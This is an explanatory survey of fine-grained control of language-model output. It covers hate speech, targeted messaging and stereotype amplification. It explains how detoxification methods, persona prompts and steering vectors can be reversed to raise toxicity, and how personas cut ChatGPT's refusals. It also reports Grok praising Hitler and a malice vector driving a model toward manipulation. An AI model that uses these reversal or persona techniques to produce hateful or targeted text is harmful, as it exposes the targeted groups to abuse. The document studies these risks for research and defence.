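# Harms from fine-grained control of generated text: hate speech, targeted messaging and amplified stereotypes

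## What is fine-grained control of generated text, and what harm can it do?

A language model is a program that writes text by assigning probabilities to the possible next pieces and drawing from them. Controlled text generation means making such a program write with chosen properties, such as a given topic, tone or form, the voice of a particular speaker, or a style suited to a particular reader. Researchers have mostly pursued it for useful ends such as polite chatbots, medical leaflets that patients can follow, and less abusive output. The same techniques can help someone who wants hateful or obscene text, and they can also produce stereotyped text when the user doesn't want it.

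### One token at a time

The pieces are called tokens, and each is a word or part of a word. Given a request and whatever text exists so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, draws a token, appends it and starts again. The probability of a whole text y in answer to a request x is therefore a product, which Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022), in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, write in logarithms as a sum:

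P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

After the words "The restaurant has changed the", a model might give "time" a probability of 0.4, "menu" 0.3 and "wallpaper" almost zero. Each token affects the probabilities of all later tokens, so a small change early on can lead to a quite different text. Control is any method of shifting these probabilities to make a wanted property more likely, whether through an instruction in the request, further training, or a change to the model's internal values while it writes.

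### Style, content and structure

A property of this kind is called an attribute. In *Bounding the Capabilities of Large Language Models in Open Text Generation*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) break down a request for a short, funny joke about research. "Joke" specifies the type of document, "short" the structure, "funny" the style and "research" the subject.

Someone who asks a model to write about a restaurant moving its Monday bookings can vary the style, content and structure of the text. The style can be formal, chatty, or simple enough for a child. In the same style, the content can be that the restaurant told everyone in good time or that a muddled message left people waiting. The structure can be a single sentence, an email with a greeting, or a list. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, where they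 wrote up 221 such events in four tones and for four kinds of reader, each with a good and a bad outcome. They then altered the tone of a Llama model's sentences from inside the model. A second model, judging blind, preferred the altered sentences for tone in 92.8% of comparisons, and 150 of 152 kept the outcome the request had specified. Tone and content can therefore change separately, at least in single sentences about simple events. They are not always so easy to separate, since a writer's subject also influences the choice of words, as Mukherjee and Dušek (2024) point out in *Text Style Transfer*.

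"Fine-grained" adds the idea of degree. Carlsson, Öhman and colleagues (2022) used the term in the title of *Fine-Grained Controllable Text Generation Using Non-Residual Prompting*. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) make it testable in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*. They give each attribute a scale from 0 (absent) to 4 (as strong as possible). They ask a model for a version at every level, have a stronger model compare the versions in pairs, and calculate how well the resulting order matches the requested one. A score of 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

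Fine-grained control here means setting several attributes of a text separately and by degree, which current methods do unevenly. For humour in stories, Google's Gemma scored 0.95 when humour was the only setting and 0.81 when the request also set a level of persuasiveness. Llama fell from 0.81 to 0.36, and Qwen from 0.92 to 0.90. These were mid-sized models working from plain instructions, so the drop is weak evidence of what stronger systems can do. *C3TG (2025)* uses a more elaborate method, pairing a language model with classifiers chosen from 17 attribute dimensions.

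### Rude, hateful, obscene, targeted

Toxicity is a score that a human rater or a classifier gives for rude, disrespectful or abusive language. Mukherjee and Dušek's example of an impolite sentence, "Shut up! the video is starting!", is rude but does not attack any group.

Hate speech attacks or demeans people because of a group characteristic such as race, religion or sexuality. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition from the United Nations. Hate speech can be polite. For example, a residents' association might write a courteous letter thanking local landlords for their trouble and asking them, for the sake of harmony, not to rent homes on the street to families of one religion. The letter contains no insults, but it demeans those families because of their religion.

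Lists of forbidden words don't handle this well. The teachers of Stanford CS324, a university course on large language models, note that harmful text may contain no "bad" words, while health advice, fiction and a group's use of slurs it has reclaimed may contain many. Classifiers can also make mistakes. In the course's examples, Google's toxicity classifier, Perspective API, gives a toxicity score of 86% to a sentence about reading Dostoevsky's *The Idiot* and a low score to the hope that someone will lose an arm.

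Obscenity is sexual text that people judge offensive; the law uses a narrower category with its own tests. A sex-education page is full of sexual words without being obscene, and an obscene story may insult nobody and mention no group. In an early case, OpenAI restricted AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on its GPT-3 model, after some users generated sexual scenarios involving minors, according to the *Survey of Generative Methods for Social Media Analysis (2021)*. The survey calls for filters that judge what a text is about, because a suspect word may appear in an innocent passage.

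Targeted messaging means writing different messages for different people or groups based on what the sender knows or assumes about them. It need not be toxic or hateful. For example, a clinic might tell parents about its evening hours and pensioners about the bus route. Tailoring becomes a concern when it exploits a weakness or relies on stereotypes, which are generalisations applied to people merely because they belong to a group.

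These words describe texts, but the people harmed may be those using the system or, as Stanford CS324 also stresses, those who later read what the users post. Because harm depends on who is affected, it also depends on the setting. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook (2025)* has developers consider whether their model should be able to write the word "Nazi", which a history teacher would need it to do.

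### When is a stereotype amplified?

Stereotype amplification occurs when the difference in how groups are written about or addressed is larger with a control applied than without it, or larger than in a stated reference text. Suppose a stereotype attaches a trait to group A. The gap is the share of texts about A that mention the trait minus the share of texts about group B that do. If the gap is g₀ without the control and g₁ with it, the control amplifies the stereotype when g₁ is greater than g₀, by the amount g₁ − g₀.

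Suppose a model writes 100 plain job references for women and 100 for men, and 20 of the women's references dwell on kindness, compared with 15 of the men's. The gap is five points. Someone then asks for a warmer tone. If the counts rise to 45 and 20, the gap is 25 points, so the warm tone has amplified the stereotype by 20 points. If they rise to 45 and 40, the references are warmer but the gap is still five points, so the stereotype has not been amplified. A single stereotyped reference cannot show whether amplification has occurred. Because a model's output varies by chance, even a comparison needs many texts on each side.

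Whether a model amplifies stereotypes can depend on the baseline. A model's warm references might be more lopsided than its plain ones and still less lopsided than the references that human managers write. A claim that a model "amplifies stereotypes" is therefore too vague to check without a stated baseline. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* suggests thinking of bias as the distance between what a system does and an "ideal" that its developers must state and defend.

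### Three routes to harm

People can deliberately misuse fine-grained control of generated text. For example, someone who wants to drive a family out of a neighbourhood could have a model write two hundred different abusive letters. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "dual use" only for the malicious reuse of technology developed without harmful intent. Its definition excludes unintended harms, such as gender disparities in machine translation.

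A careless instruction invites harm that nobody intends. Lu and colleagues observe that accurate historical fiction can perpetuate harmful attitudes from the past. For example, a teacher might ask for authentic voices from a slave-owning household and give the result to a class without comment.

Finally, harm can arise as a side effect of a harmless request. For example, a charity might ask for one version of an appeal for women and another for men, and the model might fill each with assumptions about what that group cares about. *Who Gets Which Message? (2026)* audits how such demographic instructions change the language and rhetoric of targeted text, and includes a warning that the generated messages may contain stereotypes.

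The difference affects which remedies work. Training a model to refuse suspicious requests may hinder the letter-writer, but the model would have no reason to refuse the charity's request. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference (2025)* reproduces a checklist from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, that makes nearly the same distinctions. The checklist covers harm from technology that works as intended, harm from intended uses that give incorrect results, and harm from misuse, intentional or not. The charity's appeal doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, because the charity got the two versions it asked for and the problem is the assumptions the model introduced in writing them.

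### What does control add?

People wrote all of these things long before there were language models, and the harms are not unique to AI, as Stanford CS324 acknowledges. A model can also write toxic text without fine-grained control. Kumar and colleagues gave GPT-2, an older model, 10,000 harmless openings and generated 25 short continuations of each. Without control, the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic was 52%. Their control method, set to avoid toxicity, reduced it to about 9%. Hateful output alone therefore proves little about control, which reduced the harm in this experiment. The question is what control changes compared with a human writer, or with the same model without control.

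One possibility is that fine-grained control makes disinformation cheaper to produce. The Stanford CS324 teachers argue that a campaign run by hand is slow and expensive because its text has to be fluent, persuasive and on message, and the operators must find people who write the target's language well. The wording also has to vary, because platforms can recognise exact copies of posts they have already removed. Zhang and colleagues found that assigning a model different speaker profiles produced hateful text with a wider range of wording and meaning than asking it directly. They were building training data for hate-speech detectors, and their eight models produced 791,000 usable labelled samples across 34 identity groups, which would be very laborious to write by hand.

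Control might also fit a text more closely to its reader. When Du and colleagues shifted sentences written for specialists towards a child-friendly style, the judging model chose the result over the unaltered sentence in 18 of 20 cases, though five of the 20 had surface faults. This test measured how well a text suits an audience, not whether it is more persuasive to them.

Finally, control could make harmful text harder to recognise. For example, if the insults are removed from the residents' letter but the demand is kept, a filter for abusive language has little to detect.

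Writing may not have been the main obstacle to these harms. Someone with two hundred abusive letters still has to deliver them, and an influence campaign still needs accounts and an audience. If these are harder to get than text, then making text easier to produce and better tailored adds less than the list of advantages suggests. It may add more for a lone harasser who needs only an address.

### What the makers of control methods have written

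Researchers have named the risks for years, usually in an ethics paragraph near the end of a paper. *DExperts (2021)* presents a method for lowering toxicity and acknowledges that any controllable detoxification method could be used to generate hateful text automatically. *FUDGE (2021)*, which presents a more general method, weighs the risk of harmful output and misinformation against the chance to clean up a model's language, and concludes that the research should continue. Kumar and colleagues add the risk that individuals could be targeted to influence public opinion. *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation (2023)* says that its technique for removing toxic content could also produce it, and Mukherjee and Dušek say the same of style transfer. Lu and colleagues worry that people could "mass-manufacture" fearful or angry text, but stress that dark moods have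 many legitimate uses in fiction and poetry.

Some of the newest statements focus less on open hatred. *LocUS (2026)*, which presents a method for changing a model's internal values, warns about suppressing, emphasising or disguising particular kinds of content. Du and colleagues worry about messages that are more persuasive, emotionally manipulative or misleading, especially in mental health support. A few authors also act on their concern. For example, the release accompanying *Who Gets Which Message?* leaves out any ready-made targeting system.

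These statements are weaker evidence than their number suggests. *DExperts*, *Causal ATE Mitigates Unintended Bias in Controlled Text Generation* (2023) and *CLICK* (Zheng, Ke and colleagues, 2023) all cite the same 2020 report, by Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse, on GPT-3 and extremist writing. Conferences also ask authors to think about misuse, so the papers may discuss it partly because a form required it. The statements are good evidence that the authors saw the possibility of misuse, but they provide no evidence that anyone has acted on it.

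People who see a risk don't always act on it. In 2022, Kaffee and colleagues surveyed people who work in language technology. Of the 48 who finished the questionnaire, 77% called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, and 46% thought about it often or always. When asked what they did to prevent misuse of their work, 31.8% said they took no steps. The sample is small, self-selected and almost entirely from Europe and North America, and people who cared about the subject were probably more likely to finish the questionnaire.

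## How do control methods work, and why can they be reversed?

A tool for lowering toxicity could also raise it. To push a language model away from an attribute, a control method needs a way to tell text that has the attribute from text that lacks it. The user can use that same distinction to push the model towards the attribute.

There are six main control methods. Three date from 2019 to 2021 and are now mostly out of use, because people usually control a chatbot by writing instructions for it. The older methods are still useful for understanding the newer ones, because their arithmetic is easier to follow.

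### Control codes

A control code is a label placed before a text, which a model has learned to associate with one kind of writing. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 140 gigabytes of text. They labelled each passage with its source, such as Wikipedia, Amazon's product reviews or an online forum for horror stories. The model learned the probability of a text x given a code c:

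P(x | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | x₁, c) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂, c) × …

This is the usual product of token probabilities, with each factor also conditioned on the code c, so the code affects every token. After the opening "A knife", the code "Horror" produced a story with a scream and a spider, while "Reviews" produced a review by a customer whose husband cuts up meat with the knife.

Users can combine codes to narrow the output. The code "Reviews" alone allows any opinion of any product. Adding a rating of 5.0 produced praise for a hair product, and adding a rating of 1.0 produced a complaint about a flimsy case. Web addresses also worked as codes. Keskar and colleagues made up an address for a CNN story about a US president meeting a British prime minister and changed only the year. The model wrote about Bush and Blair for 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018.

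Training fixes CTRL's list of codes, so adding a new one means more training, and the original run took 256 cores of Google's AI chips about two weeks. The codes also carry over the cultural associations of their sources and work poorly on other kinds of text. When *DExperts* tested CTRL's five-star code on openings that GPT-2 had always continued negatively, only 18.9% of the continuations were positive.

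Keskar and colleagues also ran their model in reverse to guess where a text came from. For "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent", it ranked a legal advice forum as the most likely source. A model that can write in a certain style can therefore also recognise it. Classifier guidance works in the other direction, using a program that recognises an attribute to guide what a model writes.

### Classifier guidance

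Suppose a classifier estimates P(a | x), the probability that a text x has attribute a. The probability that a text is x and also has the attribute can be written in two ways:

P(x | a) × P(a) = P(x) × P(a | x)

Dividing both sides by P(a), which is the same for every text, leaves

P(x | a) ∝ P(x) × P(a | x)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor comes from the language model and keeps the text plausible. The second comes from the classifier and favours text with the attribute.

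For example, suppose a model would continue "The potato" with a recipe 90% of the time and a laboratory report 10% of the time. A classifier gives the recipe a 5% chance of being about science and the report a 90% chance. Multiplying the two probabilities for each continuation gives 0.045 for the recipe and 0.09 for the report. Scaled to add up to one, these become 33% and 67%. The report is now more likely than the recipe, although the language model hasn't changed.

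Nobody can score every possible text this way, so *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced an approximation, PPLM, that works token by token. The program first checks how strongly the classifier detects the attribute. It then calculates the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's hidden states (its stored internal values) would most increase the classifier's score. It moves the hidden states a little in that direction, usually three to ten times, then recomputes the probabilities and draws the next token.

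Without limits, this soon produces nonsense that scores well. PPLM therefore penalises changes that move the probabilities far from the original model's, and it blends the old and new probabilities before sampling each token. A strength setting controls the process, and setting it to zero restores the original model.

The classifier can be very simple. For topics it was a list of words, and for sentiment it had about 4,000 parameters, compared with 345 million in the GPT-2 model it guided. The word list also affected the use of words that weren't on it. In one passage guided towards science, "philosophers" appeared before any listed word.

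Human raters judged 11.1% of the unguided passages to be on topic, compared with 51.7% of PPLM's. For sentiment, the share that matched the request rose from 19.3% to 73.7%. The higher figures include a second step, in which the program wrote several passages and kept the one that scored best. Guidance alone reached 46.9% for topic and 39.6% for sentiment, while selection alone, with an untouched model, reached 15.8% and 41.5%. Guidance therefore accounted for most of the gain on topic, but for sentiment it did no better than selection. It also lowered the raters' fluency score for sentiment passages from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5, though selection recovered part of the loss.

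### Experts and anti-experts

*DExperts* changes the model's token scores, or logits, but not its internal values. A program turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

The method uses two small extra models. The expert has trained on text with a wanted attribute, such as positive film reviews, and the anti-expert on text with the opposite one. If z is the main model's logit for a token, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits from the expert and the anti-expert, the adjusted logit is

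z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

where α sets the strength. A token gains if the expert finds it more likely than the anti-expert does.

Suppose a model is completing "The new waiter was" and can choose only "welcome", "late" or "useless". Its logits are 1, 1 and 0, and the differences between expert and anti-expert are 0.5, 0 and −1.5. With α = 2, the adjusted logits are 2, 1 and −3. Raising e to these powers gives about 7.39, 2.72 and 0.05, so "useless" has a probability of 0.05 divided by 10.16, or 0.5%. Changing α to −2 makes the adjusted logits 0, 1 and 3.

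| α | "welcome" | "late" | "useless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.2% | 42.2% | 15.5% |
| 2 | 72.7% | 26.8% | 0.5% |
| −2 | 4.2% | 11.4% | 84.4% |

A minus sign has turned a polite model into a rude one. The extra models are the same in both cases.

The researchers did this with real text, but only for sentiment. They trained each extra model on about 4,000 film reviews and set α to 3.2 or −3.2. On neutral openings, GPT-2 by itself wrote positive continuations 50.0% of the time, compared with 94.5% under the positive setting and 3.8% under the negative one. For toxicity, they reported results only for reducing it.

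The method needs no access to the main model's internals. It worked on GPT-3 through OpenAI's online service, which returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. About 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training on one graphics processor were enough to reduce toxicity substantially.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, which changes its parameters. The simplest version trains the model on example texts that have the desired attribute. Another version scores text the model generates and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring text more likely.

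de Langis, Koo and Kang (2024), in *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, used scoring to teach Llama 2, a model from Meta, two styles at once. The difficulty is that a model can earn a good total by mastering the easier style and ignoring the other. They therefore kept changing the weight of each style's score during training. The share of text that was both negative and informal rose from 34.1% to 60.3%. Their version of PPLM, extended to two styles, stayed at 34.0%.

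Some combinations are harder to produce than others. Text that was both negative and formal rose from 7.0% to only 37.5%. This combination is rare in human writing too, and the training penalised large departures from the original model, which made rare combinations harder to learn. The control also had unintended effects. Negative formal text contained more anger than negative informal text, and changing the style could change a passage's factual claims.

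Companies use fine-tuning to give chatbots their default personality. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this character training and notes that it can instil any trait, including bad ones. The same training program works whether the examples are kind or cruel.

### System prompts and persona prompts

Most people now control a model by telling it what to do. A system prompt contains a developer's or operator's instructions for all of a chatbot's replies. A persona prompt is an instruction to write as a named person or as a member of a group. In Lambert's example, a user asks the model to write a summary of the past month's work in the voice of a burnt-out employee.

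A prompt does the same job as a control code. The model still writes according to P(x | c), but c can now be any instruction instead of a label from a fixed list. This works because chatbots are trained to follow instructions, including many combinations that nobody planned for. A user can also easily reverse a prompt by replacing "formal" with "informal" or "kind" with "cruel".

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts, fine-tuning and three kinds of activation steering, which changes a model's internal numerical values as it writes, on four small and mid-sized models. One task was to work a subject such as carrots into answers to general requests like "Tell a story". Another was to avoid toxic replies to requests designed to provoke them. Prompts and fine-tuning were better than steering at adding a subject and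 produced more fluent text, but steering was better at removing toxicity.

This suggests that instructions add things to a text more reliably than they keep them out. If so, prompts may favour a user who wants to add something over a developer who wants to exclude it. But the study added only harmless subjects, used only simple prompts and tested no very large models, so it doesn't show that abuse would be as easy to add.

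### Activation steering

Activation steering is a newer method related to PPLM. Both change a model's activations as it generates text, but activation steering uses a direction computed in advance, while PPLM recalculates it for every token.

The usual recipe compares two sets of texts. A program records the model's internal values as it processes text with a trait and text without it, averages each set, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a list of numbers called a steering vector, v. While the model writes, the program adds a multiple of v to the internal values h at a chosen layer:

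h becomes h + αv

Anthropic's persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues presented in 2025, automate this for personality traits. As Lambert explains, the user supplies only the name and a description of a trait, such as "sycophancy" (excessive agreement and flattery). A language model then writes pairs of system prompts, one to bring out the trait and one to suppress it. The model to be steered answers questions under both kinds of prompt, and the vector is the difference between its average internal values in the two cases. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this takes five pairs of prompts and 20 questions, or 200 answers for each trait.

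A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. The researchers intended the method partly for safety, since it can detect when a model is about to show a bad trait or stop it from picking one up during fine-tuning. But to do this for malice, they had to extract a vector for malice. Lambert reports that adding more of this vector moved a model from giving slightly less ethical advice to suggesting manipulation, and eventually to producing extreme content.

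Vectors can also be added together. In later work that Lambert describes, researchers made ten vectors, one for each end of five personality dimensions, such as outgoing versus solitary. For nine of the ten, the measured trait rose almost linearly with α, which comes close to full fine-grained control.

According to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), practitioners choose the steering strength, α, by trial and error, and a value that is too low has no real effect while one that is too high damages performance. It is also unclear how well steering works on chatbots. Macocco and colleagues found that it could hardly bring a new subject into the answers of models trained to follow instructions, while Izawa and colleagues changed the personality of two such models. The two groups used different models, attributes and ways of building vectors, so the results may not conflict. Steering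 might change a chatbot's manner more easily than its subject.

### Access, skill and cost

The methods differ greatly in what they ask of a user.

| Method | Access | Skill | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control codes | A model trained with codes | Little to use them, a research team to train the model | Very high for training, almost nothing per text |
| Classifier guidance | The model's internal values | Programming, plus a classifier or word list | Several extra calculations for every token |
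| Experts and anti-experts | Probabilities of the likeliest tokens | Programming and fine-tuning | Two extra models running beside the main one |
| Fine-tuning | The model's parameters | Programming, plus examples or a scoring program | Minutes for a small model, far more for a large one |
| Prompts | A chat window | Ordinary writing | Almost nothing |
| Activation steering | The model's internal values | Programming, plus contrasting examples | A few hundred sample texts, then one addition per token |

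Prompting requires the least from the user, which helps to explain why it is now the default. The other methods are easier to use than they look, because researchers often publish their code, as they did for CTRL, PPLM and DExperts. Limited access to a model is harder to overcome. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, so all six methods are available for it. A company that offers its model only through a chat window withholds the parameters, internal values and token probabilities, so its users can control the text only through prompts.

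### Why control works in both directions

A single formula covers the older methods. Let s(x) be a score that is high when a text has an attribute and low when it doesn't. Control replaces the model's probabilities with new ones:

new P(x) ∝ P(x) × e^(λ × s(x))

A positive λ makes texts with high scores more likely, a negative λ makes them less likely, and a λ of zero changes nothing. In classifier guidance, s is the logarithm of the classifier's probability, and setting λ to 1 gives back the formula P(x) × P(a | x). *DExperts* works one token at a time, with s as the gap between the two extra models' outputs and α as λ. Fine-tuning with a score and a penalty for drifting from the original model aims at the same result. Activation steering is a rougher version that shifts the model's internal values along the direction separating the two kinds of text.

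Lowering toxicity in this way requires s, which also contains the information needed to raise it. In the potato example, a classifier that gives the recipe a 5% chance of being about science also gives it a 95% chance of not being about science. Using the probabilities of not being about science raises the recipe's share from 90% to almost 99%. Safety researchers can't build only the part that removes science, because the same classifier provides both sets of probabilities.

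However, reversing a control method can increase only what its score measures. If a toxicity classifier responds mainly to insults, reversing it will produce more insults, but nothing like the residents' courteous letter to landlords. Producing such letters would require a classifier that recognises polite hatred, so a safety tool that is better at detecting hatred is also more dangerous when reversed.

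A single direction may also miss much of an attribute. Du and colleagues compared positive and negative versions of the same events and removed the shared direction from the differences between them. Between 83% and 91% of the typical difference remained, and part of the remainder depended on tone and intended reader. Opposite attributes also don't always have exactly opposite directions. In the personality work that Lambert describes, the similarity between the outgoing and solitary vectors was −0.843, where −1 would mean exact opposites. Reversing the sign of one therefore gives a good but imperfect approximation of the other.

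### Where the symmetry fails

Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, so two prompts that differ by one word can get very different responses, even though the formula treats them alike. Changing a model's style doesn't necessarily remove its refusals. In an example from Lambert, versions of a Llama model fine-tuned to be sarcastic, caring or poetic all declined to say where to buy steroids, each in its own manner. However, *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) warns that steering a model towards even harmless traits can weaken refusals.

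Loss of fluency also limits how strongly a model can be steered. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) explains that strong steering can push a model's internal values outside their natural range, making the text repetitive. When Macocco and colleagues steered one model towards carrots, it kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot".

This limit can be tighter for strengthening a trait than for weakening it. Izawa and colleagues steered two models up and down on six traits, including malice, flattery and humour, and found that the text degraded sooner and more sharply when they strengthened a trait. They attribute this to extreme personalities being further from what the models normally write. This favours a developer suppressing malice over a misuser strengthening it, because only the developer is moving the model towards ordinary text.

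The advantage may not last. Izawa and colleagues also found that text lost much less coherence when they steered only three of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. A misuser may also not need much coherence if the goal is a one-line abusive message rather than a long disinformation article, which has to make sense throughout.

Steering text in the harmful direction does not always reduce its fluency more than steering it the other way. In the *DExperts* experiment, positive and negative steering made the text about equally unpredictable to another language model, which is a common though unreliable measure of lost fluency. Negative steering was also more effective. It turned 64.0% of continuations negative after openings that normally led to positive ones, while positive steering turned only 36.4% positive after openings that normally led to negative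 ones. The researchers suggest that it is easier to turn a positive text negative than the reverse.

de Langis and colleagues did aim for toxicity, as one of three styles in a fine-tuning experiment. Only 18.7% of the resulting text was toxic, although the other two targets, negative and informal, each appeared in more than half. Irony, the third style in another trio, reached 66.6%. This is one small model with one set of classifiers, but it shows that a method which works well for other styles can still do poorly when its target is toxicity.

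Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found steering vectors that reliably detect a concept but suppress it when added. They also developed a way to identify these vectors without generating any text, and reversing their signs improved steering in 27 of 30 experiments. Someone who reverses a safety tool therefore can't assume that adding a vector will strengthen its concept. But a short test would normally reveal the mistake, and correcting it takes only a change of sign.

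### Did PPLM bring more value than risk?

Dathathri and colleagues used PPLM to make text less toxic, but acknowledged that "nearly the same mechanism could be exploited to instead create more toxic language". They argued that such possibilities come with any general-purpose technology, and judged that on balance their work created more value than risk.

They gave little support for this judgement. Their experiments measured some of the benefit, but they did not estimate how many people might misuse the method or how much it would help them. The point about general-purpose technology is true, but it would apply equally to a method ten times as dangerous, so it doesn't show how large the risk is.

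Later evidence suggests that PPLM's risk was small, and that its benefit was smaller than it first appeared. *DExperts* compared methods on a larger set of openings and found that PPLM left GPT-2's toxicity almost unchanged, though PPLM was so slow that it was tested on only a tenth of the openings. A method that barely lowers toxicity is unlikely to raise it much. And since GPT-2 wrote plenty of toxic text without any control, someone who wanted such text had little reason to use PPLM.

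PPLM was probably most useful to other researchers, who learned from it that a tiny classifier could guide a large model without retraining. But people who want to misuse the technique can learn the same thing, and later methods require less computation. Researchers and developers gain most from a new control method, while the targets of abusive text bear most of the risk without being consulted.

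The judgement still seems reasonable for PPLM, mainly because the method was slow and weak. The makers of a fast method that works on a strong open-weight model can't use that defence. They would need evidence of how much their method helps someone who wants to do harm, compared with the prompts that person could already write.

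## Does finer control make hate speech easier to produce?

Finer control made hate speech easier to produce with the language models of 2020 to 2023. A few example sentences, or one line naming a speaker, could make an otherwise neutral model write hostile text about a chosen group. With newer models, the ease of producing hate speech depends more on whether the model refuses than on how precisely someone can direct it. Refusals can still fail, as in July 2025, when Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler while it was under instructions to match the tone of the posts it was answering.

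### From hours of training to a few examples

McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) compared GPT-2 and GPT-3 on extremist writing in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*. In 2019, their terrorism research centre had trained GPT-2 on the manifestos of white supremacist mass shooters, which took 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented machine. The model wrote convincing extremist text, but all of it sounded like a manifesto, and the researchers couldn't easily switch it to another ideology.

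GPT-3 needed no extra training. The researchers put a few posts, paragraphs or answers into the prompt, and the model wrote more text like them. It wrote manifestos for several ideologies, and forum threads in which different users held different opinions.

Their clearest experiment concerned QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret cabal of satanic elites. GPT-3 gave neutral and mostly accurate answers to plain questions about the theory, such as that there was no evidence that the anonymous person behind it was a military intelligence official. The researchers then placed three questions and answers, written from a believer's point of view, before the same questions. GPT-3 now answered as a believer, while still drawing on information about the theory from its training, and made false claims about vaccines when asked about them.

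This before-and-after comparison is fair, because only the examples changed, but it is small. The report includes a handful of samples, each from a first or second attempt, and the researchers themselves judged how believable they were. They recommended surveying readers next. They thought OpenAI's safeguards were strong and worried mainly about unregulated copies of GPT-3. Open-weight models far more capable than GPT-3 are now free to download, so that part of their forecast has come true.

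### How often did GPT-3 write what the researchers wanted?

*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) used the same technique on a much larger scale. To create training data for better hate-speech detectors, the researchers had GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half meant to be toxic and half harmless. For each group they gathered one set of toxic examples, from hate forums and Reddit, and one set of harmless examples, largely from blogs and news articles. They gave GPT-3 a few examples from a set at a time, and it wrote another sentence like them. The researchers read many of its early outputs and added the best to the sets, so the method took a good deal of human work before it ran by itself.

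In the best-known result, people labelled 94.5% of the toxic statements as hate speech. This figure covers only statements already rated toxic, so it doesn't measure how well the control worked. That depends on the share of statements *meant* to be toxic that people found toxic, which was much lower.

| Sample and method | Meant to be toxic, rated toxic | Meant to be harmless, rated harmless |
|---|---|---|
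| 125 shared requests, examples only | 67.7% | 95.2% |
| 125 shared requests, examples and classifier | 40.3% | 92.1% |
| 8,960 random statements, examples only | 57.9% | 90.0% |
| 8,960 random statements, examples and classifier | 66.9% | 93.2% |

The toxicity classifier in the table was used for a form of classifier guidance, in which it and GPT-3 had equal weight. The researchers used the classifier to counteract the examples, so that GPT-3 would produce sentences that detectors misjudge. When the examples were toxic, the classifier favoured text that it scored as harmless.

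On the shared requests, using the classifier often made the text milder by human judgment as well as by the classifier's scores. The average human rating fell from 3.75 to 2.97 on a five-point scale. In the larger sample, the text produced with the classifier was slightly more toxic, but the two methods had worked from different requests, so the shared requests give the better comparison. The more elaborate control produced less hate speech on those requests partly because the researchers wanted the classifier to push against the toxic examples. A classifier that pushed in the same direction as the examples might have raised the toxic share, but they didn't try this with toxic examples.

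In every row, GPT-3 followed harmless examples more reliably than toxic ones. Some of the misses may be the raters' mistakes. They rated a thank-you message to a misogynist online movement as harmless, probably because they didn't recognise its name, and all three raters agreed in only 55% of cases. Even so, raters judged roughly a third of the statements meant to be toxic as not toxic in the best rows, and well over half in the worst. These failures hardly matter to someone who wants one hateful post and can discard the rest, but they matter more to someone running hundreds of automated accounts without checking the output.

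### ChatGPT in character

Writing a persona prompt takes less time than collecting examples because the prompt is a single sentence. In March 2023, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues gave ChatGPT 90 personas (*Toxicity in ChatGPT*), including politicians, dictators, journalists, athletes, common first names, and bare descriptions such as "a good person" and "a bad person". In each role, the model commented on more than 100 subjects, including races, religions, genders, countries and professions. It also completed 2,000 unfinished sentences. Google's Perspective API scored the resulting half a million texts for toxicity from 0 to 1.

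| Persona | Toxicity of comments | Share of toxic requests answered | Toxicity of completed sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% | 0.09 |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% | 0.09 |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 96% | 0.42 |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 86% | 0.16 |
| Journalists | 0.29 | 70% | 0.15 |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 52% | 0.11 |

The persona made the model's language more abusive and made the model refuse much less often. The drop in refusals may matter more, since without a persona the model refused 87% of the requests designed to draw out toxic text.

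The least specific persona, "a bad person", had the largest effect. It contains almost no information about style, opinions or vocabulary, yet it produced more toxic comments than the dictators did. Naming a particular person allowed finer variation. Among male politicians, average toxicity ranged from 0.13 for Nelson Mandela to 0.35 for Richard Nixon. But when the researchers asked an earlier OpenAI model how likely each persona was to be "bad", its answers correlated strongly with the toxicity of the comments (0.7, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Naming a famous person may therefore be largely an indirect way of asking for a good or bad character.

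The kind of request also mattered. Most of the comments were responses to requests for something negative. When the personas only had to complete sentences, dictators scored 0.16, compared with 0.09 for no persona. Naming a persona therefore mostly amplified requests that were already hostile.

One exception involves users who want nothing hostile. When the researchers asked only for a comment on a subject, more than 8% of the answers still scored above 0.5. A company that carelessly tells its chatbot to speak like a brash celebrity, for instance, might find it insulting the home countries of customers who did nothing to provoke it.

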